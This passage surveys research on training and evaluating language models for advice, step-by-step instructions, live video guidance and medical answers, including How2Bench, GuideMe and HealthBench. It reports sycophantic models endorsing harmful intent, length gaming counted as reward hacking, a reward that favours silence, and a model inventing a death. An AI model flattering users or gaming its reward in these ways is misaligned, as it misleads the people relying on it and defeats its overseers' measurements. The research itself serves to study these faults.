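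Real messages can contain more. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), from Meta, describes a method in which a model uses a follow-up message to rewrite an unsatisfactory reply, and training then favours the rewrite over the original. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a signal for each word of the original reply:

signal = log P(word, given the user's next message) − log P(word, without that message)

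Both probabilities also depend on the request and the earlier words. In one example, a user who wanted only "yes" or "no" complained after getting a whole sentence. Words that become less likely once the model is given the complaint get a negative signal. If a user reported that the wires were still live after turning off the light, the same calculation should pick out the second step of set A. This would locate the error without a paid annotator, but the user would have discovered it while doing electrical work. A user who gives up or gets hurt may not write back.

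In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested how often an AI judge would miss such faults. They took answers to 500 hard requests, mostly about software, mathematics and logic, and had a model plant a fault in each. One kind of fault was a crucial omission. For example, a database command meant to delete inactive accounts lost its condition, so it would delete every account. A larger model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a smaller one (Qwen3-8B) then revised the answers, with or without a simulated user's explanation of the fault. The researchers repeated the test on 1,000 real complaints from public collections of conversations.

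The last column below covers only cases in which the revision with feedback fixed the fault and the revision without it didn't.

| Faults and revising model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | AI judge preferred the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted, larger model | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Planted, smaller model | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.9% |
| Real complaints, larger model | 70% | 89% | 34% |
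| Real complaints, smaller model | 26% | 53% | 54% |

In the remaining cases the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, preferred the faulty answer or rated the two equal, seemingly because it gave too much weight to improvements in style. But when it compared an original answer with a copy that lacked one crucial detail, it chose the original 98.7% of the time, so it could evidently detect the omission when little else had changed. This is a good reason to use training pairs that differ in one step, like those of CH-Wang and colleagues.

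The figures for real complaints are less reliable. A complaint counted as "fixed" if an AI judge rated the revision as doing what the user asked, even if the user was wrong, and the judge's verdicts agreed only weakly with a human check. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also used a model to filter out complaints that wouldn't apply to everyone with the same question, such as wanting a pasta recipe to be vegan, so the results cover only the 47.9% of complaints that passed. They revised answers but didn't train a model on the feedback, so the effect on training remains a prediction.

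### Human advice as a reference

Users have little reason to complain about a reply that agrees with them. But someone who has half decided to join a start-up may need a challenge they wouldn't ask for. Kumar, Vold and colleagues studied how often models challenge people in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026). They gave 1,280 personal situations from Reddit to GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and compared their advice with top-rated human replies. An AI judge classified each reply by whether it comforted or challenged the person, and whether it helped them see the situation realistically and make their own choice.

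The judge put 91–99.8% of the models' replies in a single category, constructive reassurance, compared with 46% of the human ones. Another AI judge put 55–79% of the models' replies and 14% of the human ones in that category, so the size of the gap is uncertain, though both judges found more reassurance in the models' replies. In the open model Olmo-3-7B, the share of reassuring replies was 27% before any assistant training, 70% after training on demonstrations and 78% after direct preference optimisation. Most of the shift therefore came before the model learned from any preference comparisons.

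Training on the human replies, the obvious remedy, worked badly. After it, Olmo challenged people much more often, and many of the challenges were cynical. When 178 people with experience of giving advice ranked the results, they put each of three imitation models above the original only about a quarter of the time, both for what the advice seeker would want now and for what would help in the longer term.

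Kumar and colleagues then tried to copy the approach of the human replies without their wording. GPT-5.4 turned each human reply into a short description of what the person seemed to need. Olmo wrote three replies with this description and three without it, and the researchers trained it on one of the six. In one version, they chose the reply that an AI judge rated highest for quality, based on tone, understanding, honesty, potential harm and unnecessary length. In another, they chose the reply whose approach best matched the human one in how comforting or challenging it was and how realistic it was. The trained models received only the situation.

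| Training | Matched the human approach | Challenged when warranted | Challenged when unwarranted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 23.6% | 13.5% | 2.0% |
| Human replies | 12.5% | 52.6% | 11.7% |
| Guided replies, chosen at random | 30.2% | 34.9% | 3.6% |
| Highest judged quality | 30.6% | 34.5% | 3.0% |
| Closest in approach | 32.6% | 39.5% | 4.5% |
| Closest in approach, then rewarded for quality | 40.7% | 51.0% | 6.4% |

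In the first column, a response counts as a match only if it takes the constructive version of the human approach, so a model gets no credit for copying cynicism. AI judges produced all these figures and also decided whether a challenge was warranted.

Choosing by closeness gave more warranted challenges than choosing by quality, and slightly more unwarranted ones. The difference is modest, and the figures for quality come from a single training run. Choosing a guided reply at random did about as well as choosing by quality, which suggests much of the improvement came from the guidance used to write the replies.

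The order of training mattered more. When the researchers rewarded the original model for quality without first teaching it the human approach, it made only 28.6% of warranted challenges. For example, one man asked if he was wrong to deliberately pull out in front of a speeding car. A sample reply after training on quality alone said that others might see this as reckless, while the reply after both stages told him directly that it was reckless and had put people at risk. Rewarding quality can apparently improve challenges once the model tends to make them, but it does less to get the model to make them in the first place.

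In a second study, 159 people compared four of the models. They ranked the model trained in both stages above the original 56.3% of the time for expected longer-term help, but only 49.5% of the time for immediate preference. They also rated its potential for harm 0.21 points higher on a seven-point scale, although the AI judges had rated it less harmful. One possible danger is that a model invents details. After training on the closest replies, the model answered a post about a son's overdose by mentioning a "recent loss", though nobody had died.

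Volunteers did most of the human work when they wrote the original advice, and reusing it takes little extra effort. Doing so also brings in the preferences of Reddit voters, who may upvote confident or cruel replies. Participants in both studies judged advice to strangers and predicted whether it would help, but nobody checked what happened to the people who had asked for it.

### Asking the other people involved

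Advice about a conflict also affects people outside the conversation. Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, build training pairs from simulations of those people:

1. A fixed copy of the model lists people with a stake in the situation and keeps the three most relevant.
2. The model in training writes ten replies, some of them from those people's points of view.
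3. The fixed copy classifies each reply as endorsing or criticising the user. It then plays each stakeholder, and the user, and accepts or vetoes the reply on their behalf.
4. Training favours replies that everyone accepts over replies that anyone vetoes.

In one example, a researcher is too busy to review papers for a conference and wants an AI to write the reviews. The stakeholders are the papers' authors, the conference official in charge of the reviews and the researcher's partner. The researcher might accept a reply about the importance of self-care, but the authors might veto it.

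Averaged over four models, the method reduced how often the models endorsed statements of harmful intent from 34.4% to 3.4%. On general advice, it reduced the gap between the models' endorsement rate and that of human replies from 17.8 to 8.0 percentage points. For posts by people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, the models said the poster was not at fault in 75.0% of cases before training and 34.1% after it. When both sides of a conflict told their story separately, the models told both that they were not at fault in 62.9% of cases before training and 26.6% after it.

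For Qwen3-8B, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tried simpler alternatives. The figures are endorsement rates.

| Method | General advice (human replies: 49.6%) | Harmful intent (target: 0%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 82.6% | 52.3% |
| Prompt to consider stakeholders | 68.1% | 12.7% |
| Model picks the better reply itself | 88.9% | 59.2% |
| Preferences inferred from human replies | 89.4% | 8.4% |
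| Simulated stakeholders | 48.9% | 2.8% |

To infer preferences, the researchers had an AI judge label each human reply as endorsing, neutral or critical. Training then favoured model replies with the same label as the human reply to that question. By the third round the model ranked every training pair correctly, but on new requests for general advice it still endorsed users far more often than people did. A label from one non-expert's reply may be too noisy to learn from. It also carries much less information than the guidance in Kumar and colleagues' experiments, which affected what the model wrote. The requests with harmful intent had no human replies, so the researchers always made criticism the target, which worked well on new cases.

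The close match to the human rate on general advice is less impressive than it looks, partly because the researchers had tuned the method on separate questions from the same dataset to reach that rate. Endorsement also fell with each round of training, from 83% after the first to 45% after the third, so the result depends on when training stops. The rates count only replies that explicitly endorse or criticise the user, which were 28% of the trained model's replies and 12% of the original's. A model could also match the overall rate without endorsing the right people. On the Reddit conflicts, the trained model was more likely than the original to blame people whom other users had cleared.

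The method also had practical problems. After the main training, in 27% of its replies to statements of harmful intent, the model spoke as one of the stakeholders, for instance by describing the stakeholder's hurt feelings as its own. An extra round of training reduced this to 5%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the simulated stakeholders vetoed every reply, leaving nothing to train on until the researchers changed the prompts and settings.

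The main drawback is the amount of computation, since each question needs many simulated judgements, although the data made with the 8-billion-parameter model also worked for a 32-billion-parameter model. No human stakeholders took part, so the vetoes may reflect stereotypes in the model about employers, partners or parents. All the gains were in how AI judges classified replies, and there is no evidence about whether users or the people around them were better off. A veto can also protect the wrong interest. In the job offer example, the user's current manager has a stake in the decision, so a simulated manager might reject every reply that supports leaving.

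## Tests of whether step-by-step instructions would work

Marking the faulty step in a set of instructions helps only if somebody can recognise the fault, which can be hard even for a careful reader. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro's instructions for selling a share of a flat left out the 30 days that co-owners have to buy it first. In the reference procedure that Chang and colleagues took from the web, this wait comes after each co-owner has received the terms of the sale. In Gemini's version, a notary drafts the notification, the seller posts it and keeps the receipt, the notary prepares the sale agreement, and the seller signs it and collects the registered documents. Each step is sensible, but a seller who followed them could sign while the co-owners still had the right to buy.

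These instructions are hard to test directly, because a test would need a flat, co-owners and a buyer. Comparing the wording with the reference doesn't work well either, because many versions are valid. In Claude Opus 4.5's version, the seller completes the sale after "the statutory waiting period", with no mention of 30 days. That is enough for a seller who can ask the notary how long the period is. The order of steps can vary too. *From Instructions to Assistance* (Toschi, Brunello and colleagues, 2026) matched videos of people assembling 53 pieces of IKEA furniture to the manuals. People sometimes skipped ahead or went back, and the early steps were the most interchangeable, probably because it rarely matters which dowels go in first.

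A single omission can make all the correct steps useless. If each step independently had a 95% chance of being right, 77% of five-step procedures would contain no mistakes, compared with 46% of fifteen-step procedures.

### From web pages to a yes-or-no score

Chang and colleagues built their test from 980,000 web pages that a classifier had labelled as tutorials or how-to guides, spread evenly over 14 topics such as law, food and electronics. They processed the pages in five stages, mostly using GPT-4.1:

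1. GPT-4.1 looked for a sequence of steps on each page and extracted the steps and their goal.
2. Simple rules removed repetitive procedures and those with fewer than 5 or more than 15 steps.
3. GPT-4.1 removed procedures that depended on a particular company or product, required clicking through a program, consisted only of calculation or creative work, had no fixed order, or made no sense.
4. It rewrote the goals to be more specific, tidied the steps and listed the tools and materials they used.
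5. A last check removed any remaining nonsense.

This produced 351,162 procedures and cost $5,717. The researchers put 500 from each topic into a 7,000-procedure benchmark called How2Bench and kept the rest for training.

A model taking the test receives the goal, the list of tools and materials, and the number of steps. It must write exactly that many steps, each a single short sentence. An AI judge then compares the answer with the reference and lists any critical failures. These include omissions, extra actions, contradictions and severe vagueness, if they are serious enough to stop the reader from reaching the goal. One example is a set of instructions for a wooden toy in which the reader has to cut the wood into five equal pieces and later arrange them from largest to smallest. Failing to mention removing old labels when packing a parcel is not a critical failure, because the reader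 probably has a new box.

The score is a simple proportion:

score = procedures with no critical failure / all procedures

An answer with one critical failure therefore counts the same as an answer with five. This is appropriate for the flat sale, where the other steps are of little use without the wait.

GPT-5 scored 68.0%, Claude Opus 4.5 64.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 56.1%, while two open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored 30% and 35%. All of the models did worse on longer procedures. For GPT-5, each extra step multiplied the odds of an answer without critical failures by 0.85, so five more steps would reduce a 68% chance to about 48%. Electronics and industrial work were among the hardest topics, even after the researchers adjusted for the number of steps.

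### Do people agree on what a critical failure is?

At first they hardly did. In the early pilots, some annotators marked every difference from the reference as critical, while others overlooked obvious failures because the text read well. Chang and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares how often annotators disagree with how often they would disagree if they gave out the same labels at random:

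alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Alpha measures agreement between annotators, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for random labelling. It was 0.273 in the pilots. The researchers then improved the training materials, set a qualification test and chose the three annotators who understood the task best. These three checked 200 procedures for critical failures and reached an alpha of 0.593. A majority of the three found a failure in about half of the procedures, so two random labels would disagree about 50% of the time. This alpha therefore means that two annotators disagreed on about 20% of procedures.

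Agreement on where the first failure occurred was low (alpha = 0.307). The people who highlighted bad passages for CH-Wang and colleagues had similar trouble agreeing on exact locations. This disagreement makes it hard to reward each step separately, and it is why the How2Bench score covers the whole procedure.

GPT-5 agreed with the majority of annotators on 83.0% of the 200 procedures, nearly as often as individual annotators agreed with the others (85–88%). Using GPT-5 to judge all 7,000 procedures costs about $15 per model tested, which becomes expensive when training requires hundreds of thousands of judgements. How2Judge, a model with 8 billion parameters, was therefore trained to imitate about 73,000 of GPT-5's verdicts. It agreed with the human majority 80.5% of the time.

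How2Judge missed about a fifth of the failures the majority found. The share it misses must vary between models, because one small model at an early stage of training scored below 0.1%. The missed failures are probably concentrated in fluent, nearly correct instructions, which readers are also most likely to trust.

### Training on the score

Chang and colleagues then trained three models on up to 100,000 of the remaining procedures, using How2Judge's verdict as the reward. The training compared several answers to each request, as CADDIE does for advisers, but the reward came from a judge that only read the instructions.

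Each answer could earn 1 point for having no critical failure, 1 for the right format and up to 1 for a suitable length. Answers within 20% of the reference's length earned the full point for length, and the reward fell quickly outside that range. The researchers also trained two of the models without the length reward.

| Model | Score before training | Score after training | Score after training without length reward | Length without length reward (reference = 1) |
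|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 30.3% | 43.5% | 54.4% | 1.34 |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.5% | 48.6% | 67.0% | 1.53 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 27.3% | 37.9% | not tested | not tested |

Without the length reward, the 8-billion-parameter model almost matched GPT-5. Chang and colleagues regard this as length gaming, a form of reward hacking. In their early experiments, rewriting a procedure at greater length could raise its score even when they tried not to add information. Some of the longer answers may really have been better, since supplying a missing cooking time takes extra words, but the scores don't show how many.

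The length reward is a blunt remedy. By its formula, an answer 53% longer than the reference loses 0.87 points, nearly as much as for a critical failure. The average reference is 97 tokens, so a model can add about 19 tokens, or one short sentence, before the penalty starts. The light switch answer might just have room for a step telling the user to test for voltage, but probably not for an explanation of how to do it as well.

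The trained models also improved by 9–11 points when GPT-5 judged the same answers, and by 7–9 points when Gemini 2.5 Pro did. This suggests that they didn't just learn to score well with How2Judge. Gemini's verdicts are the better check, because How2Judge had learned from GPT-5. The three judges disagreed much more about the absolute scores. For the trained Qwen3-8B, How2Judge found no critical failure in 49% of answers, GPT-5 in 41% and Gemini in 28%, so the score is a poor estimate of how many of the instructions would work.

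Models may also score well because they have memorised the web pages behind the benchmark. To test this, the researchers showed two Olmo models some of the source pages up to ten times near the end of training. The models could then predict the text of those pages almost word for word. Yet they scored only a few points higher on procedures from pages they had seen ten times than on procedures from pages they had not seen. The smaller model scored 16.5% versus 14.0%, and the larger model scored 37.9% versus 33.3%. Most of the gain came from the first exposure.

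Training with the reward on science procedures alone raised Qwen3-8B's score on legal procedures by 14.9 points, almost as much as training on all 14 topics did. Science pages can't have taught the model property law, so it seems more likely that it learned to use knowledge it already had, for example by including a condition it would otherwise have left out. It may also have learned a style that the judge favours. Results with Olmo 3 7B fit the first explanation. Training with the reward added only 3.6 points when it started from a version that had completed 10% of its initial training on text, compared with 20.3 points when it started from the finished version.

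Training models to imitate the reference procedures was much less effective. It improved models without assistant training only slightly, if at all, and lowered the scores of those that already had it, in one case from 30.2% to 22.1%. A model can write a valid procedure that looks nothing like the reference, and imitation training penalises it for doing so. Rewarding the model for avoiding critical failures didn't noticeably harm its other abilities, since average scores on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming rose by 0.1–1.1 points.

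### Newer models and newer procedures

*StepBench* (Rahmani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied the same definition of a critical failure to 6,885 procedures from the instruction site wikiHow. Its GPT-5 judge agreed with people 85.5% of the time, and a smaller judge trained on that judge's verdicts agreed 82.5% of the time. The smaller judge found no critical failure in 92.1% of the procedures written by GPT-5.6-Sol, a newer OpenAI model. This result isn't directly comparable with GPT-5's 68% on How2Bench, because the procedures and rules differ, but it suggests that the best models now make few obvious mistakes on everyday tasks.

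The same model did worse on narrower tests. When Rahmani and colleagues gave it all the correct steps in random order, it restored the original order 63.0% of the time, and only 33.1% of the time when there were nine or more steps. Some of its other orders may have been valid, as with the IKEA dowels, so these figures may understate its ability. Valid alternatives are less likely to explain its errors on a second test, in which the researchers replaced one step with a step from a different procedure on a similar topic. GPT-5.6-Sol identified the replaced step 66.5% of the time, and the best model tested did so 71.1% of the time. A model that writes good instructions can apparently still be mediocre at checking someone else's, which matters if a user asks it to check a procedure they found online.

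Rahmani and colleagues also tested the models on 214 procedures that wikiHow published in 2026. After they adjusted for topic and length, the share of complete procedures without critical failures was 16.2 percentage points lower than on the main set, averaged over all models and settings. Accuracy at spotting the intruding step hardly changed. The new articles may be harder in some other way, but the drop means that memorisation could matter more than the Olmo experiment suggested. Showing a model one page ten times doesn't reproduce how popular instructions appear on many websites in many wordings.

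### What the score leaves out

Both benchmarks assume that the reference works. GPT-4.1, which had also extracted and rewritten the How2Bench references, accepted 96.6% of them as reasonable, leaving about 240 doubtful ones. When three annotators checked a sample of 200 wikiHow procedures after AI editing, a majority judged only 81.5% to be correct, even though subject experts had co-written almost all of the original articles. How2Judge's instructions nevertheless describe the reference as guaranteed to achieve the goal. In one of their examples, the judge has to compare two ways of applying a mixture of tea tree oil and cider vinegar to treat head lice, and whether the mixture gets rid of lice doesn't affect the verdict.

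The score is also a weak measure of safety. Chang and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to tidy the references by removing optional and conditional steps, rephrasing or deleting anything that said what not to do, and keeping only what was necessary for the goal. A voltage test could easily be removed at this stage, because the light comes on without it. The judge relies on the reference and uses as little outside knowledge as possible, so leaving out the test would then not lower a model's score. Chang and colleagues do list unsafe actions among the common failures, but a judge that works this way is more likely to detect a dangerous step in the answer than a precaution missing from both the answer and the reference.

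Refusals always count as critical failures, so GPT-5 scored zero when it declined to give detailed steps for one laboratory procedure involving DNA. Zero may be the right score for refusing to explain a harmless procedure, but a model trained on this reward would also learn to answer dangerous requests if the training data contained any. Chang and colleagues planned to remove high-risk activities from the data before releasing it.

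The researchers gave human annotators 200 procedures but excluded any that required specialist knowledge, which are the ones readers most need help with. The 83.0% and 80.5% agreement rates therefore apply only to tasks that a layperson can assess. Nobody has shown that the judges are as good at assessing electrical work or property law.

Nobody carried out any of the procedures. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) criticised earlier datasets for metrics that don't reflect whether a procedure would succeed. Its own score reflects this better than counting shared words does, but Chang and colleagues call it a proxy that can't replace expert review or a real test where safety is critical. A person who follows the instructions may also fail because of a stiff screw or a misread step, which comparing two texts can't reveal.

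### Guidance while someone is working

An assistant that could watch through a camera might catch these problems as they happened. For example, it could see that someone had turned off the wrong breaker and stop them before they touched a wire. It would also have to stay quiet most of the time to do this well.

*GuideMe* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with videos of people cooking, handling objects, doing everyday tasks and exercising. The full set of 2,458 videos, lasting 224 hours, came from existing datasets with labels for each action and mistake. A language model turned these labels into 47,775 examples of what an assistant should say and when. The researchers used 473 of the videos for testing. At each test moment, the model being tested sees the last 60 seconds of video and a record of what the assistant has said so far. It then has to stay silent, give the next instruction,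 confirm that a step is complete, or point out a mistake and explain how to fix it.

One measure, sF1, matches the model's remarks to the reference remarks by time and meaning. Suppose the reference contains 10 remarks and the model makes 20, of which 8 match with an average similarity of 0.6. The total similarity is 4.8, which gives a precision of 24% when divided by the model's 20 remarks and a recall of 48% when divided by the 10 reference remarks. The sF1 is their harmonic mean, 32%. In the actual tests, Gemini 3 Pro scored 36.5% and GPT-5.2 scored 32.5%.

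A second test measured whether models spoke at the right moments. The percentages below are shares of all test moments. The overall score gives 100 for correct silence, 0 for speaking or staying silent at the wrong time, and an AI judge's rating of the content for speaking at the right time.

| Model | Correctly silent | Spoke needlessly | Silent when needed | Spoke when needed | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
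| Gemini 3 Pro | 17.5% | 19.0% | 22.0% | 41.5% | 44.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13.4% | 30.6% | 16.8% | 39.2% | 38.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 35.2% | 7.9% | 37.9% | 19.0% | 45.7 |
| Dispider | 43.6% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 0.1% | 43.6 |

Gemini 3 Pro missed about 35% of the interventions it should have made (22.0 / 63.5). Liu and colleagues report this as 22%, but that is a share of all test moments, including those that called for silence, since the four outcomes add up to 100%.

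The overall score is easy to misread because a model can do well by staying silent. Dispider, a model designed for live video, said almost nothing and still scored nearly as well as Gemini 3 Pro. When the researchers tested models at every second of the video, where silence is nearly always right, Doubao-Seed-1.8's score rose from 38.6 to 90.3, even though it now spoke at the right time in only 1.6% of cases. Using this score as a training reward could produce an assistant that stays silent even when someone reaches for a live wire.

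The models handled mistakes less well than routine instructions. Gemini 3 Pro's sF1 was 42.0% for instructions, 33.8% for pointing out errors and 34.3% for corrections. In one video, someone making a pizza in a mug reached for the sauce, and the reference response was a reminder to use marinara instead of salsa. GPT-5.2 told them to add a tablespoon of pizza sauce. Some reference responses are less useful. A few minutes earlier, the assistant was supposed to interrupt the same person to recommend a clean, dry measuring spoon, though staying silent may have been better.

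These results probably overstate how well the models would do on their own. By default, the conversation record contained the reference remarks, so a model that had just given a bad instruction continued as if it had given a good one. When the researchers instead used the model's own remarks in a test on 100 videos, Gemini 3 Pro's sF1 fell from 35.7% to 28.0%, and the moments when it wrongly stayed silent rose from 23% to 36% of the total. The people in the videos also never heard the models, so the benchmark can show whether a correction resembles the reference but not whether the person would have understood it in time.

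### How much detail to give

Someone who has wired ten switches may only want to hear "now connect the new switch", while a beginner needs to know which screw to loosen. *Improving Proactive AI Assistance with Hierarchical Procedural Understanding* (Lee, Won and colleagues, 2026) introduces training data and a benchmark with guidance at three levels of detail. For a printer, the first phase is to turn it on and load the paper, the first step within that phase is to turn it on and press start, and the first action is to press the power button. At each level, the next instruction is due as soon as the person finishes the previous part of the task.

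Lee and colleagues used 11,119 samples from 7,232 first-person videos and kept 1,112 samples for testing. In addition to sF1, they reported two measures of timing. The first, gF1, ignores what the model says and looks only at when it speaks:

gF1 = square root of (F1 for speaking × F1 for staying silent)

Each F1 combines precision and recall for that choice, so a model that always speaks or never speaks gets 0. The second measure, PQS, resembles the overall score in GuideMe, and a model that never speaks gets 50. The results below are for step-level guidance.

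| Model | sF1 | gF1 | PQS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always silent | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 41.2 | 59.0 | 41.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B before training | 38.4 | 9.6 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B after training | 50.2 | 72.0 | 55.8 |

Before training, the Qwen model spoke at almost every opportunity. Training on when to speak corrected most of this. Across four models, the average of the three step-level measures was 6–10 points higher after training on all three levels than after training on steps alone. One likely reason is that a model that can follow individual actions can better detect when a step is finished.

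The advantage over Gemini was partly due to training on similar data. On a separate benchmark, the trained Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 49.0 on the three measures, compared with 51.4 for Gemini 3 Flash Preview. At the level of individual actions, all four trained models had a PQS below 50, which is worse than that of a model that never spoke.

Lee and colleagues also tested what happens when a user asks for more or less detail halfway through a task. Models that received the request as part of the conversation mostly failed to adapt, perhaps because all the earlier guidance was at the old level. In the researchers' own system, the trained model always produces guidance at all three levels, and a small language model chooses which to show. This system scored 70.9, averaged over the three measures and four kinds of switch, compared with 13.8 for making the request in the conversation.

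The user still has to ask for help, but a beginner who hears "connect the new switch" may think they know how and put a wire on the wrong terminal. An assistant would therefore need to judge the user's ability from what it sees, which Lee and colleagues leave to future work. Their tests also used the reference remarks as the conversation history and expected a single order of steps, so a good assistant could look wrong if the user sensibly did the job in a different order.

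## Expert scoring criteria for advice, and training on the scores

Checking a recipe or a repair guide for critical failures requires a reference procedure. When a parent types "My baby has a fever", no standard answer exists, because the right advice depends on the baby's age and other symptoms. A doctor can still write a rubric listing what a good reply would include and must never include, and an AI judge can use that rubric to score any reply.

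HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is a large set of such rubrics. OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries on 5,000 realistic conversations in 49 languages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. The model being tested writes the next reply in each conversation, and each conversation has its own rubric. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a similar Chinese benchmark, counts 48,562 criteria in HealthBench, with a median of 11 per conversation.

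Most criteria add points when a reply meets them, but some describe faults and subtract points. GPT-4.1 marks each criterion as met or unmet. The score is the points earned minus the penalties, all divided by the positive points available. This is the usual rubric formula, as Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues explain in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

Suppose the rubric for the fever question has four criteria:

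- says that a baby under three months old with a fever needs urgent medical care (8 points)
- asks how old the baby is (5 points)
- explains how to take the baby's temperature (2 points)
- recommends aspirin, which can cause a rare but dangerous illness in children (−6 points)

A reply that meets the first two criteria but also recommends aspirin scores (8 + 5 − 6) / 15 = 7/15, or 47%. A reply that asks the baby's age and explains how to use a thermometer, but never mentions urgent care, scores (5 + 2) / 15, which is also 47%. A reply that meets all the positive criteria and avoids aspirin, but recommends ten times the safe dose of paracetamol, would score 100%, because no criterion covers the dose. Strengths can make up for a serious fault under this scoring method, unlike under the critical-failure score used for how-to instructions.

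### How often doctors agree

Doctors also checked a sample of replies themselves. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 doctors about whether a reply met a criterion. Usually two doctors judged each case, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They marked 77% of the criteria as met, and two doctors who assigned labels at random at that rate would disagree only 35% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha would therefore be a little under 0.4, compared with 0.593 for the annotators who looked for critical failures.

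OpenAI reported 55–75% agreement among doctors, and agreement in the same range between doctors and GPT-4.1. These figures are probably lower because they give equal weight to met and missed criteria. On one such measure, macro F1, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports 0.65 for the average doctor and 0.71 for GPT-4.1. The grader therefore predicts a doctor's verdict about as well as another doctor does, which is a modest standard given how often doctors disagree.

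Little of the disagreement came from a few unusually harsh or lenient doctors. Differences in overall strictness accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of seven outliers changed the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. Missing information mattered more. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when a conversation lacked context or contained ambiguous wording, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. If the parent doesn't give the baby's age, for example, one doctor may picture a newborn and another a two-year-old. But missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, most of which remains unexplained. Doctors largely agreed on clearly good and clearly bad replies and split on borderline ones. This is awkward for training, which often has to rank several similar replies from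 the same model.

### Criteria for emergencies and uncertainty

HealthBench also has 34 consensus criteria, each of which applies to many conversations. At least two doctors validated their use. They concern the main decision in a conversation, such as whether the reply makes an emergency referral clear or buries it in other text. Six cover emergencies and nine cover uncertainty. For uncertainty, doctors sorted conversations into those where more information would help, those where medicine has no clear answer, and those with no real doubt. A good reply would ask a question in the first case, admit the uncertainty in the second, and avoid needless hedging in the third.

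Unsafe advice can fail these criteria by delaying care, and it can also trigger a penalty in the rubric for a particular conversation. For example, one rubric includes a penalty for listing a hormonal contraceptive as non-hormonal, an error that could mislead someone with a medical reason to avoid hormones.

The consensus criteria are much easier to meet than the full rubrics. In 2025 OpenAI reported that seven of its models scored 32–60% on the full rubrics and 83–93% on the consensus criteria.

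### HealthBench Professional

In April 2026 OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, which covers clinicians' work in consultations, documentation and medical research. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, about a third of the examples came from doctors looking for models' weaknesses. OpenAI also included the hardest conversations at 3.5 times their normal rate. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on its own and 59.0 as part of ChatGPT for Clinicians. Doctors with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7.

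Choosing examples that expose models' weaknesses should, if anything, have favoured the doctors. But the score depends heavily on how much of the rubric a reply covers, so a short, sensible reply can lose many points. Before the launch, doctors tried ChatGPT for Clinicians in 6,924 conversations and rated 99.6% of its responses safe and accurate. Doctors can evidently be satisfied with a response that misses a large share of the available points.

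OpenAI now adjusts scores for length, so that longer replies don't score higher just by covering more. LLM Reference, a site that tracks benchmark results, lists a length-adjusted 60.5 for GPT-5.6-Sol in July 2026 and warns that Anthropic's HealthBench scores aren't comparable. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* reports that GPT-5.5 Instant, a faster model released in May 2026, performs about as well on health tests as the company's most capable models.

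### Using rubrics as rewards

In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues used an AI judge's rubric scores as the reward in training. The judge can mark each criterion separately, with a program adding up the points, or read the whole rubric and give a single score. Adding up the points is more common.

Writing a rubric for every request is expensive. *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) therefore condensed the HealthBench criteria for one theme, working with health data, into 29 reusable ones. A program grouped criteria with similar meanings, and experts corrected the groups. For example, rules against inventing a patient's details and against inventing laboratory results became one rule about staying faithful to the evidence. For each new request, a language model picks the relevant criteria. Each desirable criterion that the response meets scores 1, each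 undesirable one it meets scores −1, and the rest score 0. The reward is the average of these scores.

Yang and colleagues scored the trained models using doctors' original rubrics. Health-SCORE produced better models than generic criteria or rubrics that GPT-4.1 wrote for each request, and its results were close to those from training on the doctors' own rubrics. Health-SCORE also did best on a separate Chinese benchmark, which is stronger evidence because its criteria came from HealthBench.

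Selecting only the relevant criteria raised scores substantially. On health data tasks, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 0.416 with selection and 0.279 with all 29 criteria, while an 8-billion-parameter one scored 0.345 and 0.051. However, the selected criteria all count equally, so a dangerous recommendation lowers the score only as much as good formatting raises it.

Published documents can supply rubrics too. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), Goel, Hazra and colleagues used a language model to extract research goals and matching rubrics from scientific papers. They then trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to write research plans, with a frozen copy of the same model as the grader. Only the grader was given the rubric, so its scores could carry useful information even though it was no more capable than the model being trained. In a study that took 225 hours, machine-learning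 experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70% of research goals. They also approved 84% of the extracted rubrics.

The study is good evidence that rubric training can produce plans experts find more promising, but the experts judged the plans without carrying them out. Mahmoud and colleagues also cite it to warn that gains measured by a model grading itself may not hold up under stronger graders.

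### When the training grader makes mistakes

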